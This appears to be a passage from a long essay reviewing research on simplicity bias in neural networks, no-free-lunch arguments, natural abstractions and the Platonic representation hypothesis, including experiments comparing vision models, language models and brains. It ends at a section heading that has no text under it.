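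Batterman and Woodward's main point is that the data matter as much as the learner. With the same bias, a network can memorise images with random labels and learn nothing that helps with new ones, then generalise well when the labels are real. They conclude that no single ordering of hypotheses from simple to complicated suits every subject. As an example, they mention that networks had done worse than decision trees on tables, where adjacent columns need not be alike. TabPFN's success with tables fits their argument, since its bias came from data that resembled tables and not from a design that suited photographs.

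### Local physics and non-local questions

Even if every physical process is local, many questions about its results are not. Poggio and colleagues point out that calling an image compositional is misleading, because only a function of the image can be compositional. For example, we can ask whether a photograph shows a cat, and we can also ask whether it has an odd number of white pixels. The light that formed the image followed the same local laws in both cases. But any patch of fur is evidence about whether there is a cat, while no patch is evidence about whether the number of white pixels is odd until we have counted them across the whole picture.

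Encryption is an even clearer case. A computer encrypts a photograph through a short series of simple physical steps, so the output has the kind of history that Lin and colleagues describe. Yet good encryption leaves no pattern that a learner without the key can find. Lin and colleagues mention cryptography as a deliberate attempt to produce data that look random. A local, step-by-step origin therefore lets someone who knows the steps describe the data briefly, but it does not guarantee that anyone can learn the steps from the data.

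The word "compositional" can also be too broad to exclude anything. Poggio and colleagues acknowledge that every function a computer can calculate is a composition of elementary operations. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that can carry out any computation even though each cell responds only to its neighbours. Local rules alone therefore do not limit how complicated the results can be.

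A narrower definition of composition excludes almost all functions. There are 2^256 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each string of eight bits. A fixed binary tree with seven nodes, each computing any of the 16 functions of two bits, can produce at most 16^7 of them, or about 268 million. But Pearl's result about the size of a class implies that any other 268 million functions would have the same statistical guarantee. To explain successful learning, we still need evidence that small trees with informative parts can approximately compute the answers to real questions, and for photographs and text that evidence is indirect.

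### Problems that evolution selected

Poggio and colleagues found the explanation from physics unsatisfactory and suggested another. A neuron in the cortex cannot connect to every other neuron, so brains must build their answers from local steps. Animals survive if this method works well enough on the problems that matter to them. Poggio and colleagues conjectured that the brain's wiring also shapes human language and the questions people ask about images. Learnable problems would then seem common partly because they are the ones we notice.

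This cannot be the whole explanation, because local wiring would be useless if no problem that mattered for survival had a local solution. People also solve problems that had no role in their evolution. Cosmologists, for example, infer the density of dark matter from a trillion telescope readings by working in a few manageable stages. On the other hand, scientists tend to work on problems where they expect progress, and nobody keeps a full record of the questions they abandon. Solved problems are therefore a biased sample, and they probably make the world look more learnable than it is.

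## From 2018: the preference of neural networks for simple functions

Even if many real problems have simple solutions, a learner benefits only if it is biased towards them. It isn't obvious that neural networks are, because they can represent almost any function of their inputs. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that standard image networks could fit photographs with random labels almost perfectly. Such a network can also represent countless functions that fit the real labels equally well but fail on new photographs, yet training usually finds one that works. Since 2018 several groups have argued that this happens because random settings of a network's weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones.

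### Random weights

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and one binary output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so we can write any function the network computes as a string of 128 output bits. There are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such strings, and the network can produce almost all of them. The researchers set the weights at random, without training, up to ten billion times, and recorded which function resulted each time.

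If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be about one in seven billion billion. In fact many functions came up repeatedly. Their frequencies followed a Zipf curve, on which the function of rank r has probability

1/(r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1/(89r).

The most common function on this curve has a probability of about 1.1%, more than 10^36 times the average. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws are enough to check only about the first ten orders.

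Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the paper used Lempel–Ziv complexity instead. This measure comes from file compression and is low when a string keeps repeating earlier parts of itself. All the common functions had low complexity. They also tended to have short logical formulas and outputs that rarely changed when one input flipped.

A counting argument explains much of this. Suppose that a function comes up with probability 1/1,000. At most 1,000 functions can be that common, so a program that contains a description of the network can list them and pick out this one with about ten more bits. Any common function therefore has a short description. Kamaludin Dingle and colleagues had turned this reasoning into a bound,

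P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b do not depend on f. The bound works in one direction only. It allows a function with a short description to be very rare, and parity is probably an example, since flipping any input changes its output.

Training might favour different functions from those that random weights produce, so Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained the small network many times on part of a target function. The probability that training found a particular function was close to the probability that random weights fitting the data produced it. Wilson cites a more direct test from 2022, in which Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until a network fitted the training set, instead of training it. The results on new cases were competitive with those of ordinary training. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from the network's design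 and not from the training procedure.

### Cancelling the growth in complex functions

A mild preference for simple functions would not be enough, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, argue that networks predict well because their prior cancels this growth. If each function of complexity K has a probability near 2^(−K), the 2^K functions at every level of complexity have about the same total probability. With a slightly weaker preference, such as probabilities of 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 would together be 2^8 = 256 times as probable as functions of complexity 20.

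To test the argument on networks with a weaker bias, they used neurons with an S-shaped response curve, for which a wider spread of initial weights makes complex functions more common. With a spread of 1, the functions at each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions dominated because there were so many more of them.

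Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fitted them perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse and typically learned functions more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

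They also capped the complexity of the functions that each learner could return. Once the cap was above the target's complexity, raising it further made the unbiased learner steadily worse but hardly affected the strongly biased network. A strong enough soft bias can therefore have the same effect as a restriction bias without excluding any functions.

This experiment is better evidence than the original counts because it changes the bias and measures the effect on prediction. The spread of initial weights could also affect training in other ways. But Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the functions found by training would be, using only the prior and the chance that a function fits the examples. For instance, a function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs fits 64 random examples with probability 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. Their predictions captured the main differences between the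 two kinds of network.

The full calculation could not be repeated for images. But as the argument implies, networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR10 photographs made more errors when their initial weights had a wider spread.

### A theorem about incompressible labels

A preference for simple functions helps only if real labels are fairly simple, and the statistics of photographs did not show whether they are. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) addressed the labels directly in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, starting with a theorem about labels that have no structure.

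A classifier that gives probabilities can also compress labels. Standard coding methods use about log₂(1/q) bits for a label to which the classifier gave probability q, which is the log loss from universal induction. Anyone who has the inputs, the classifier and these code bits can reconstruct every label. But uniformly random labels can hardly ever be compressed, because there are too few short programs. Any bits that a classifier saves on random labels must therefore reappear in its own description. For n random labels from C classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss of every classifier p is at least

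log₂ C − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n

bits per label, where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier and c is a constant. Take a million random yes-or-no labels and a classifier that needs 100,000 bits to describe. Ignoring the constant, it loses at least 0.9 bits per label, when guessing loses one.

This theorem applies to almost every random data set individually, whereas Wolpert's averages over targets. It also concerns the fit to all n labels, including any that the classifier trained on, so it does not measure off-training-set error. Compressibility does not guarantee that learning is possible, as the example of encryption shows.

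Goldblum and colleagues then compressed real labels. They trained networks in which only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers could vary, and counted the bits needed to store those numbers, store the program that ran the network (about 2.5 kilobytes) and correct the network's errors. On most of their tabular datasets and on two collections of photographs, the total was far below the n log₂ C bits that random labels need. This is strong evidence that real labels, like real images, are far from uniform.

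### Tables as pictures

Goldblum and colleagues trained a network built for photographs on tables of data, because a bias that suited only photographs would not explain much about learning in general. The tables covered subjects such as clicks on advertisements and airline delays. Each row became a small picture with one pixel for each feature, in which adjacent pixels had no special relationship. The network, a small convolutional one, still learned to predict the labels well, although it is designed for images in which adjacent pixels are related.

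They also calculated an upper limit on each network's true error from its training error and its compressed size. They concluded that a preference for low complexity explains almost all of the networks' success, because the limits were close to the errors on test data. The experiment shows that a bias designed for images need not prevent learning on other kinds of data, but the calculation does not fully support their explanation. It explains why a compact network that fits the training set also fits new rows, but not why any compact network fits airline delays at all.

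### Language models before and after training

Goldblum and colleagues next measured the probabilities that language models assigned to number sequences of different complexity. They built the sequences from small formulas with addition, multiplication and integer division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and the largest version of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 had been trained on human writing, in which simple sequences are common.

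Another test used GPT-2 models with random weights. The complexity of a sequence was the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0, 0, 0 has complexity 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1 has complexity 2. Each model generated 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2, untrained (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
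| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

With so many sequences, the difference between the untrained models and uniform chance is statistically beyond doubt, but it is less than 0.4%. Training produced almost all of the preference for repetition. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a far larger bias in untrained networks. One likely reason is that an untrained language model picks each symbol at random with nearly equal probabilities, whereas their small network's output followed directly from its weights. Whatever the reason, the GPT-2 results are weak support for the idea that language models start with a useful simplicity bias.

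### Choosing among 100 million models

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason for experts to choose a suitable model for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues reply that a computer can make this choice by testing candidates on held-back data, and that the risk of choosing a model that was merely lucky is small. Suppose we test 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples. With 99% probability, the true error of the winner exceeds its error on those examples by at most

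√((ln 10^8 + ln 100) / 40,000) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The paper gives 3.4 points, the result of leaving out a factor of 2 in the denominator. The correct figure makes their argument slightly stronger.

They extend the argument to all models that a short program can specify, and mention a good vision model whose code fits into 280 characters. This extension is less convincing because, at eight bits per character, there are 2^2,240 possible programs of that length, and for 20,000 examples the same formula allows a gap of 20 points. The real gap may be much smaller, but the formula does not guarantee it. The guarantee is also of little use if all the candidate models are bad.

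A soft preference for the less flexible of two models can also replace a choice between them. GoogLeNet, a small image network, scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 69.8% on the much larger ImageNet. A larger and more flexible transformer scored 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on ImageNet. Goldblum and colleagues mixed the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the transformer. The mixture scored 93.9% and 81.1%, matching the better network on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the mixture scored 72.0%, about three points below GoogLeNet alone.

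### Tasks that need jagged functions

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks on which the usual bias does harm. They did this by changing the activation function, the curve that each artificial neuron applies. Most networks use the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, or a smooth variant of it. Teney and colleagues instead built the curve from straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. They used meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve predictions on held-back data.

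One measure of a trained network's complexity adds up the sizes of all the rises and falls in its output along a straight line from one training example to another. Jagged functions score higher than smooth ones.

On four standard image-classification tasks, the learned curves improved accuracy very little. When the search started from a ReLU, it produced a curve close to the GeLU, a widely used smooth curve. Teney and colleagues then used the same images but had the network output the class number as a quantity, so that a picture of a seven should produce the value 7. Accuracy fell, and the learned curves now clearly helped, by allowing more jagged functions. Changing only the form of the answer was enough to change which bias worked best.

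Predicting from tabular data often requires a function that changes abruptly. For example, the prediction may need to change more between Friday and Saturday than between Monday and Friday. On 16 real tables, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and replacing ReLU with learned activation functions closed the gap. Learning a separate function for each column worked best, and sometimes beat the trees. The best level of complexity varied between tables, and on some of them ReLU networks were already close to it.

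The largest gains came on arithmetic-like tasks such as adding two numbers modulo 27. ReLU networks often memorise the training examples for such a task long before they can predict new ones. With a learned activation function that looked like a sine wave, networks learned modular addition about ten times as fast. A single activation function learned on 22 such tasks together reached an average accuracy of 61.5% across them, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs.

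Teney and colleagues attribute these gains to favouring more complex functions, but that depends on how they measure complexity. Addition modulo 27 is jagged, because the answer drops from 26 to 0 whenever the sum reaches a multiple of 27, but it also has a very short description. The ReLU networks therefore failed on a target that is simple in terms of program length. They prefer smooth functions, which is different from preferring short programs. A sine-like activation function makes a repeating pattern easy to express. Changing the activation function thus changes which functions are simple for the network, just as changing the language changes which functions have short descriptions.

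A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to the wrong feature. Teney and colleagues joined handwritten digits to CIFAR10 photographs so that either half of the picture predicted the label. ReLU networks relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. Learned activation functions could shift the networks towards the photographs, though not completely. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues from such cases that we should distrust simple solutions to problems that engineers have long failed to solve, because such solutions probably rely on superficial features that will fail elsewhere.

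These experiments used small networks, and the learned curves had the advantage of being tuned on each task's own data. Teney and colleagues accept that the usual bias works well on average, but their results show that it is not best for every task. They suggest that ReLUs suit image classification so well partly because engineers developed networks by trial and error on images.

### The missing theorem

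In August 2026 Sterkenburg and colleagues objected to the whole argument. The theorems of classical learning theory link good prediction to simple classes of rules, meaning classes with low capacity, such as a low VC dimension. They don't cover modern networks, whose classes are large enough to fit random labels. The problem is especially clear when labels are noisy. If a random tenth of all yes-or-no labels are wrong, no rule can have a true error below 10%. A network that fits its training set perfectly must then have an error rate at least 10 percentage points higher on new cases, however much data it has.

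Researchers have therefore turned to the simplicity of individual functions. They argue that among all the functions that fit perfectly, training finds one that is smooth, has small weights or has a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that they know of no comparable theorem linking any of these properties to good prediction. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the problem look like an established principle of method.

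The simplicity of an individual function is also hard to define. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, yet its capacity is infinite, because each possible pattern of positive and negative labels on suitably placed points is produced by some value of α. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects two of the rival notions by showing that the standard practice of keeping a network's weights small is already a strong preference for algorithmic simplicity. This makes the idea of a simple network more coherent but does not explain why simple networks should be right.

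Wilson had already given the best reply in 2025, with a bound that applies to individual functions. Give every rule h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's true error exceeds its training error by at most

√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The proof divides the permitted chance of failure among the rules in proportion to their weights, so the size of the class does not matter. If a rule that takes k bits to describe has weight 2^(−k), then with 95% confidence, a 1,000-bit rule's error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on 50,000 training examples by at most 8.3 percentage points. A refined version of this method guarantees an error below 16.6% on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of parameters.

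Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such a bound is tight only when rules that fit the data have high weights, which is an assumption about the problem. The proof supports this, because it holds for any weights chosen in advance. In a language where the same rule takes 100,000 bits to describe, the bound allows a gap of 83 points.

But the objection is too strong if it implies that simplicity in a fixed language provides no guarantee. Someone who chooses the language first and then finds a short rule with a low training error has good reason to trust it on further cases from the same source, even without believing that the world is simple. If the world were complicated in that language, every short rule would have a high training error. This leaves unexplained why short rules, in the languages that networks in effect use, fit so many real data sets.

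### Simple worlds, simple data sets and local assumptions

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the possibility that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nobody can ultimately justify the principle, but argues that induction needs some such starting point. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general assumption hard to believe. They add that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that we can't then use the world's simplicity to explain that success.

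The second complaint is less serious than it looks, because we often count an explanation's ability to account for the facts as evidence for it. The complaint would be serious only if there were no other evidence, and the laws of physics provide some. A harder problem is that a world could be simple to describe in terms of physics but complicated to express as a ReLU network. Modular addition, for example, is complicated to express this way.

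Perhaps, instead, people make data sets simple. Scientists decide what to measure, sort it into categories and standardise the results, and these steps could leave patterns that a flexible learner can find. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that this covers every case, since developers collect text from the internet with little preparation. Teney's image experiment partly supports the proposal, because numbering the classes made the same photographs harder to learn from. Text is also less of an exception than it seems, because people wrote it for readers who had to be able to follow it.

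The most modest option is that the assumption holds only in particular domains, as Batterman and Woodward argue for images. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this as a retreat because it replaces one general principle with separate investigations of which bias suits which subject. Some of those biases may have little to do with simplicity. Ohad Shamir's 2022 work also suggests that the assumption is domain-specific, since it found that fitting noisy data perfectly can be harmless on one learning problem only if it is harmful on others.

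Wilson's defence of soft biases makes the retreat less damaging, because data can override a soft bias. Wilson cites networks with a soft preference for rotational symmetry. They predicted the properties of molecules as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and did much better when the symmetry was only approximate or absent. A preference that does not suit the task can still slow learning, as it does with modular addition.

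The local view fits the experiments best. Networks designed for photographs can learn tables, so the domains need not be narrow, but the best bias still differs between images, tables and arithmetic. To explain success and not just describe it afterwards, a local account would have to let researchers predict which network suits a data set before training it. Teney and colleagues list this as an open problem.

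## From 2021: whether different learners arrive at the same abstractions

Even if no single bias suits every task, learners that succeed at many of the same tasks might come to summarise the world in similar ways. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. The world has structure that many tasks share.
2. A learner that succeeds at many tasks must exploit this structure.
3. Only a few ways of exploiting it are efficient.
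4. Successful learners therefore converge on similar abstractions, whether evolution or engineers produced them.

We need to define "similar" carefully, because learners can store the same information in different forms. In the number puzzle, one learner might store the line f(x) = x as a slope and an intercept, and another as the values f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. We can calculate either pair from the other, so we can reasonably say that these learners share an abstraction. We can also calculate the slope from a table of all nineteen values, but a learner that stores the table has not summarised anything.

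### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, the details of a system that matter far away from it usually fit into a short summary. For example, to predict a gas's effect on a machine, we need the gas's temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are the concepts people typically use, and a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. Wentworth thought the hypothesis, if true, would make AI alignment much simpler, because AI systems would learn roughly the concepts people have.

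Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of this precise. A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and later toss it another 1,000 times. The batches are related, since 700 heads in one leads us to expect about 700 in the other. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

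- Mediation: once we know the latent, neither batch tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: either batch alone is enough to work out the latent.

The coin's bias meets the mediation condition exactly. It meets the redundancy condition approximately, because 1,000 tosses usually reveal the bias to within about three percentage points.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that satisfies mediation determines every latent that satisfies redundancy. A redundant latent can be learned from either batch alone, so it must be common to both, and a mediating latent accounts for everything they have in common. Their example is which side of the coin came up more often. If all biases are equally likely at first, seeing one batch reduces the average uncertainty about the majority side in the other from one bit to 0.058 bits. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the roughly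 6% of coins that are almost fair. The theorem then implies that any latent that exactly satisfies mediation determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

They also prove a converse. Suppose Alice wants to be sure that her latent can be calculated from whatever mediating latent Bob uses. Bob could use the complete record of the first batch, or of the second, since each record trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either batch alone, so it has to be natural.

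This guarantees that Alice can translate Bob's latent into hers, but not that Bob has her concept. If he stores 1,000 tosses, he is like the learner that stores a table. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to favour natural latents, because these are the smallest ones that explain the link, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

The theorem also assumes that both learners make the same predictions. If Bob expects every coin to reverse its bias tomorrow, he can see the same tosses as Alice and still disagree with her about the next batch. The no-free-lunch theorems and Goodman's riddle concern this kind of disagreement, so natural latents become relevant only after learners have settled it.

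### The choice of variables

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan wrote the main published critique, *Natural Abstractions*, in 2023. They formalised several of Wentworth's earlier proofs. They objected that the theorems dealt with infinite limits while real abstractions are finite, that the theory did not explain how a mind encodes an abstraction, and that few experiments had tested what was mostly an empirical claim. Wentworth largely agreed about the theory, and the 2025 theorems allow for finite data and approximation.

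A harder objection is that the definition depends on how we divide the world into variables. Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred division because causes act locally, so variables that each mix the states of five distant patches of space, for instance, would make no sense. The critics answered that physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and these variables mix the positions of all the particles.

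The ugly duckling theorem raised the same difficulty about similarity, which also depends on the features we choose. Locality makes some choices much more reasonable than others but does not single one out. The 2025 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that both learners divide their observations in the same way. This assumption is easy to accept for two batches of tosses, but less obvious for a bat and a person in the same cave.

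### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can test for convergence directly in neural networks because they can inspect the networks' internal states. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In the paper's analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the networks increasingly represent the world that produced them.

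Huh and colleagues proposed three causes of convergence between networks. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks can express more representations, so they are more likely to find the best one, if there is one. A bias towards simple functions would also steer large networks away from needlessly complicated solutions. This last cause is the least secure, because changing a network's activation function can change which functions are simple for it. Networks with the same components may therefore agree partly because engineers gave them the same bias.

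Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by checking whether both represent the same items as similar. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented as most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the average proportion of these neighbours that match. It would be about 0.01 for two unrelated models and 1 for identical ones.

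Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely. The highest score was 0.16, or 1.6 matching neighbours out of ten. This is about 16 times chance but far from a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues left open whether it counts as strong alignment. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

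Their theoretical argument concerns networks that learn which observations occur together. In an idealised world, such a network makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))].

This is large when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and text, so networks trained on either learn the same similarities. In a modest real example, Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the human arrangement of colours both from how often colours appear together in photographs and from language models.

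But pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that language may not capture the experience of a solar eclipse. Their hypothesis also identifies the end point of convergence with the probability distribution of events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that this distribution is not itself a representation, so it is unclear what the networks are supposed to converge to.

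### Translating without a dictionary

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provided striking evidence for a shared structure. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a text. One network's embeddings are normally incompatible with another's, but Jha and colleagues learned to translate between them without any examples of the same text embedded by both networks.

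Their translator had to produce embeddings that a second network could not distinguish from real ones, recover the original embedding after a round trip, and preserve the similarities between texts. For one pair of networks, removing any of these requirements reduced the accuracy from 91% to zero. The method can work only if the two sets of embeddings have a similar overall shape, because nothing else indicates which point corresponds to which.

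In tests on batches of 8,192 new texts, the translated embedding was closer to the correct one than to any other in the batch 82% to 100% of the time for pairs of networks with different underlying designs. For medical records, which were unlike the training texts, the rate for such pairs fell to between 1% and 60%. The rate for translation to or from CLIP, a network trained on both pictures and captions, ranged from near zero to 72%.

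This is strong evidence that text networks organise familiar material in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that this organisation reflects the structure of the world, since the networks all learned from human writing. The poor results on medical records suggest that the shared structure is clearest where their training data overlap.

### Correcting the similarity scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why similarity scores can rise with network size even if the networks have nothing in common. With only 1,024 items, some measures give positive scores to unrelated networks, and these scores increase with the number of values in each representation. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so comparisons between deeper networks are more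 likely to produce a high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times, recalculating the best match each time. They counted only the similarity above what shuffled data would normally produce. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that depends on the overall pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure based on nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close together but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

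You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, they linked all the items into one tree with the smallest total distance, then counted the links that two trees shared. This score also rose with the networks' capacity. But when they gave a shared link little credit unless its length nearly matched in both networks, only about 6% of the agreement remained. This supports a weaker form of convergence, in which different networks represent the same things as related, but not as equally closely related. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that the association between performance and similarity is limited to the nearest-neighbour measure.

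### Fifteen million pictures

In a small collection, two models may give an item the same nearest neighbour only because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues therefore repeated the test with much larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a flaw in the measure does not fully explain the drop.

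Koepke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they do not match. When they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the score stayed stable. Vision and language models therefore group items into similar broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

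Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which could explain the difference. Koepke and colleagues tested this by generating captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement at first, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models. Language models agreed closely with one another about the fine distinctions, so those distinctions were not just noise.

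When Koepke and colleagues measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, they also found that newer language models did not continue the upward trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, partly restored the trend in November. The correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 when they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Similarity did not increase significantly with mathematical ability, which has less to do with what things look like.

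| Models compared | Pictures searched | Proportion of ten neighbours that match |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language, best pair (Huh and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.16 |
| Vision and language (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| Vision and language (Koepke and colleagues) | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Vision and language, good captions (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | above 0.3 |
| Two models of the same kind (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | about 0.5 |

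These results are compatible, because Herbst and colleagues searched small collections, where only broad similarities matter. Their results show that good captions reveal more agreement about broad categories, but not that this agreement extends to fine distinctions. Some of the remaining difference may come from individual captions. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that averaging the representations of several captions for the same picture increased alignment, up to about ten captions. But *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) concludes that no linear mapping fully aligns vision and language models, because things that are similar in pictures may be dissimilar in text.

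### Models and brains

Comparing vision models with language models reveals little about evolved learners, since engineers built both. Comparing models with brains is a better test. Researchers show the same photographs to a network and to people in a brain scanner. They then fit a weighted sum of the network's internal values to predict activity in each small part of the brain, and test it on new photographs. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an implication of the Platonic hypothesis, that if brains share the common representation, whatever moves models towards it should also make them more like brains.

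In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues published a comparison of 224 vision models with human brain responses. They compared models that differed in one respect but were otherwise as similar as possible. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity about equally well, despite their different architectures. The training task also made little difference, since models that learned from images alone did about as well as models that learned to match images with captions. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

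These results suggest that networks with different built-in biases can become similarly brain-like if they are trained on similar data. But Conwell and colleagues also found that models with clearly different internal representations could predict brain activity equally well. They warned that the usual methods may be too flexible, because a weighted sum can pick out the features that a model shares with the brain and ignore the rest. Equal scores therefore do not show that the models, or the brain, use the same abstractions.

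In 2025 Joséphine Raugel and colleagues trained versions of one vision model that differed in size, amount of training and type of image. All three affected how closely the model resembled the brain, and the largest models trained on the most human-centred images came closest. The effect of size and training fits the Platonic hypothesis. The effect of the images suggests that the models were also approaching a specifically human representation of the world.

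The best-known difference between people and vision networks is that people rely more on shape, while the networks usually rely more on texture. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published tests with altered pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, chose it only about 22% of the time, even though it recognised ordinary photographs well. A ResNet-50 trained on images whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings chose the shape 81% of the time.

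The gap has since narrowed. In 2023 Google researchers reported 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. In 2025 Tom Burgert and colleagues argued that the original test had exaggerated the problem by forcing a choice between conflicting cues. When they removed shape, texture and colour separately, they found convolutional networks relied mainly on local details of shape. The original result is therefore no longer good evidence of a fixed difference between brains and networks, though it still shows that two learners can name the same objects correctly for different reasons.

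### Shared data

The measured regularities of images and text are good evidence that many tasks share structure. It is less clear that the networks agree because of this structure, since people chose what to photograph and write about, and how to describe it. Koepke and colleagues think we should expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree about broad categories. A language model and a vision model could both separate dogs from wolves because people write about the two animals differently and photograph them in different places.

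*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection. An internal state that occurs in a network whenever a picture contains a dog may represent dogs or a broader category, such as "dog or something that looks like one in photographs". If the two categories coincide in the data, correlation does not show which one the state represents, just as the emeralds observed so far fit both "green" and "grue". Two networks could therefore share a state and still respond differently to new cases.

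Learners may also agree because people designed them in similar ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human abilities and favour methods that suit the available computer chips. Comparisons with brains only reduce this problem, because the networks in those comparisons still learned from photographs that people took. A more informative test would train networks on recordings that nobody framed or labelled, made by sensors unlike human eyes and ears.

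### Equal success with different summaries

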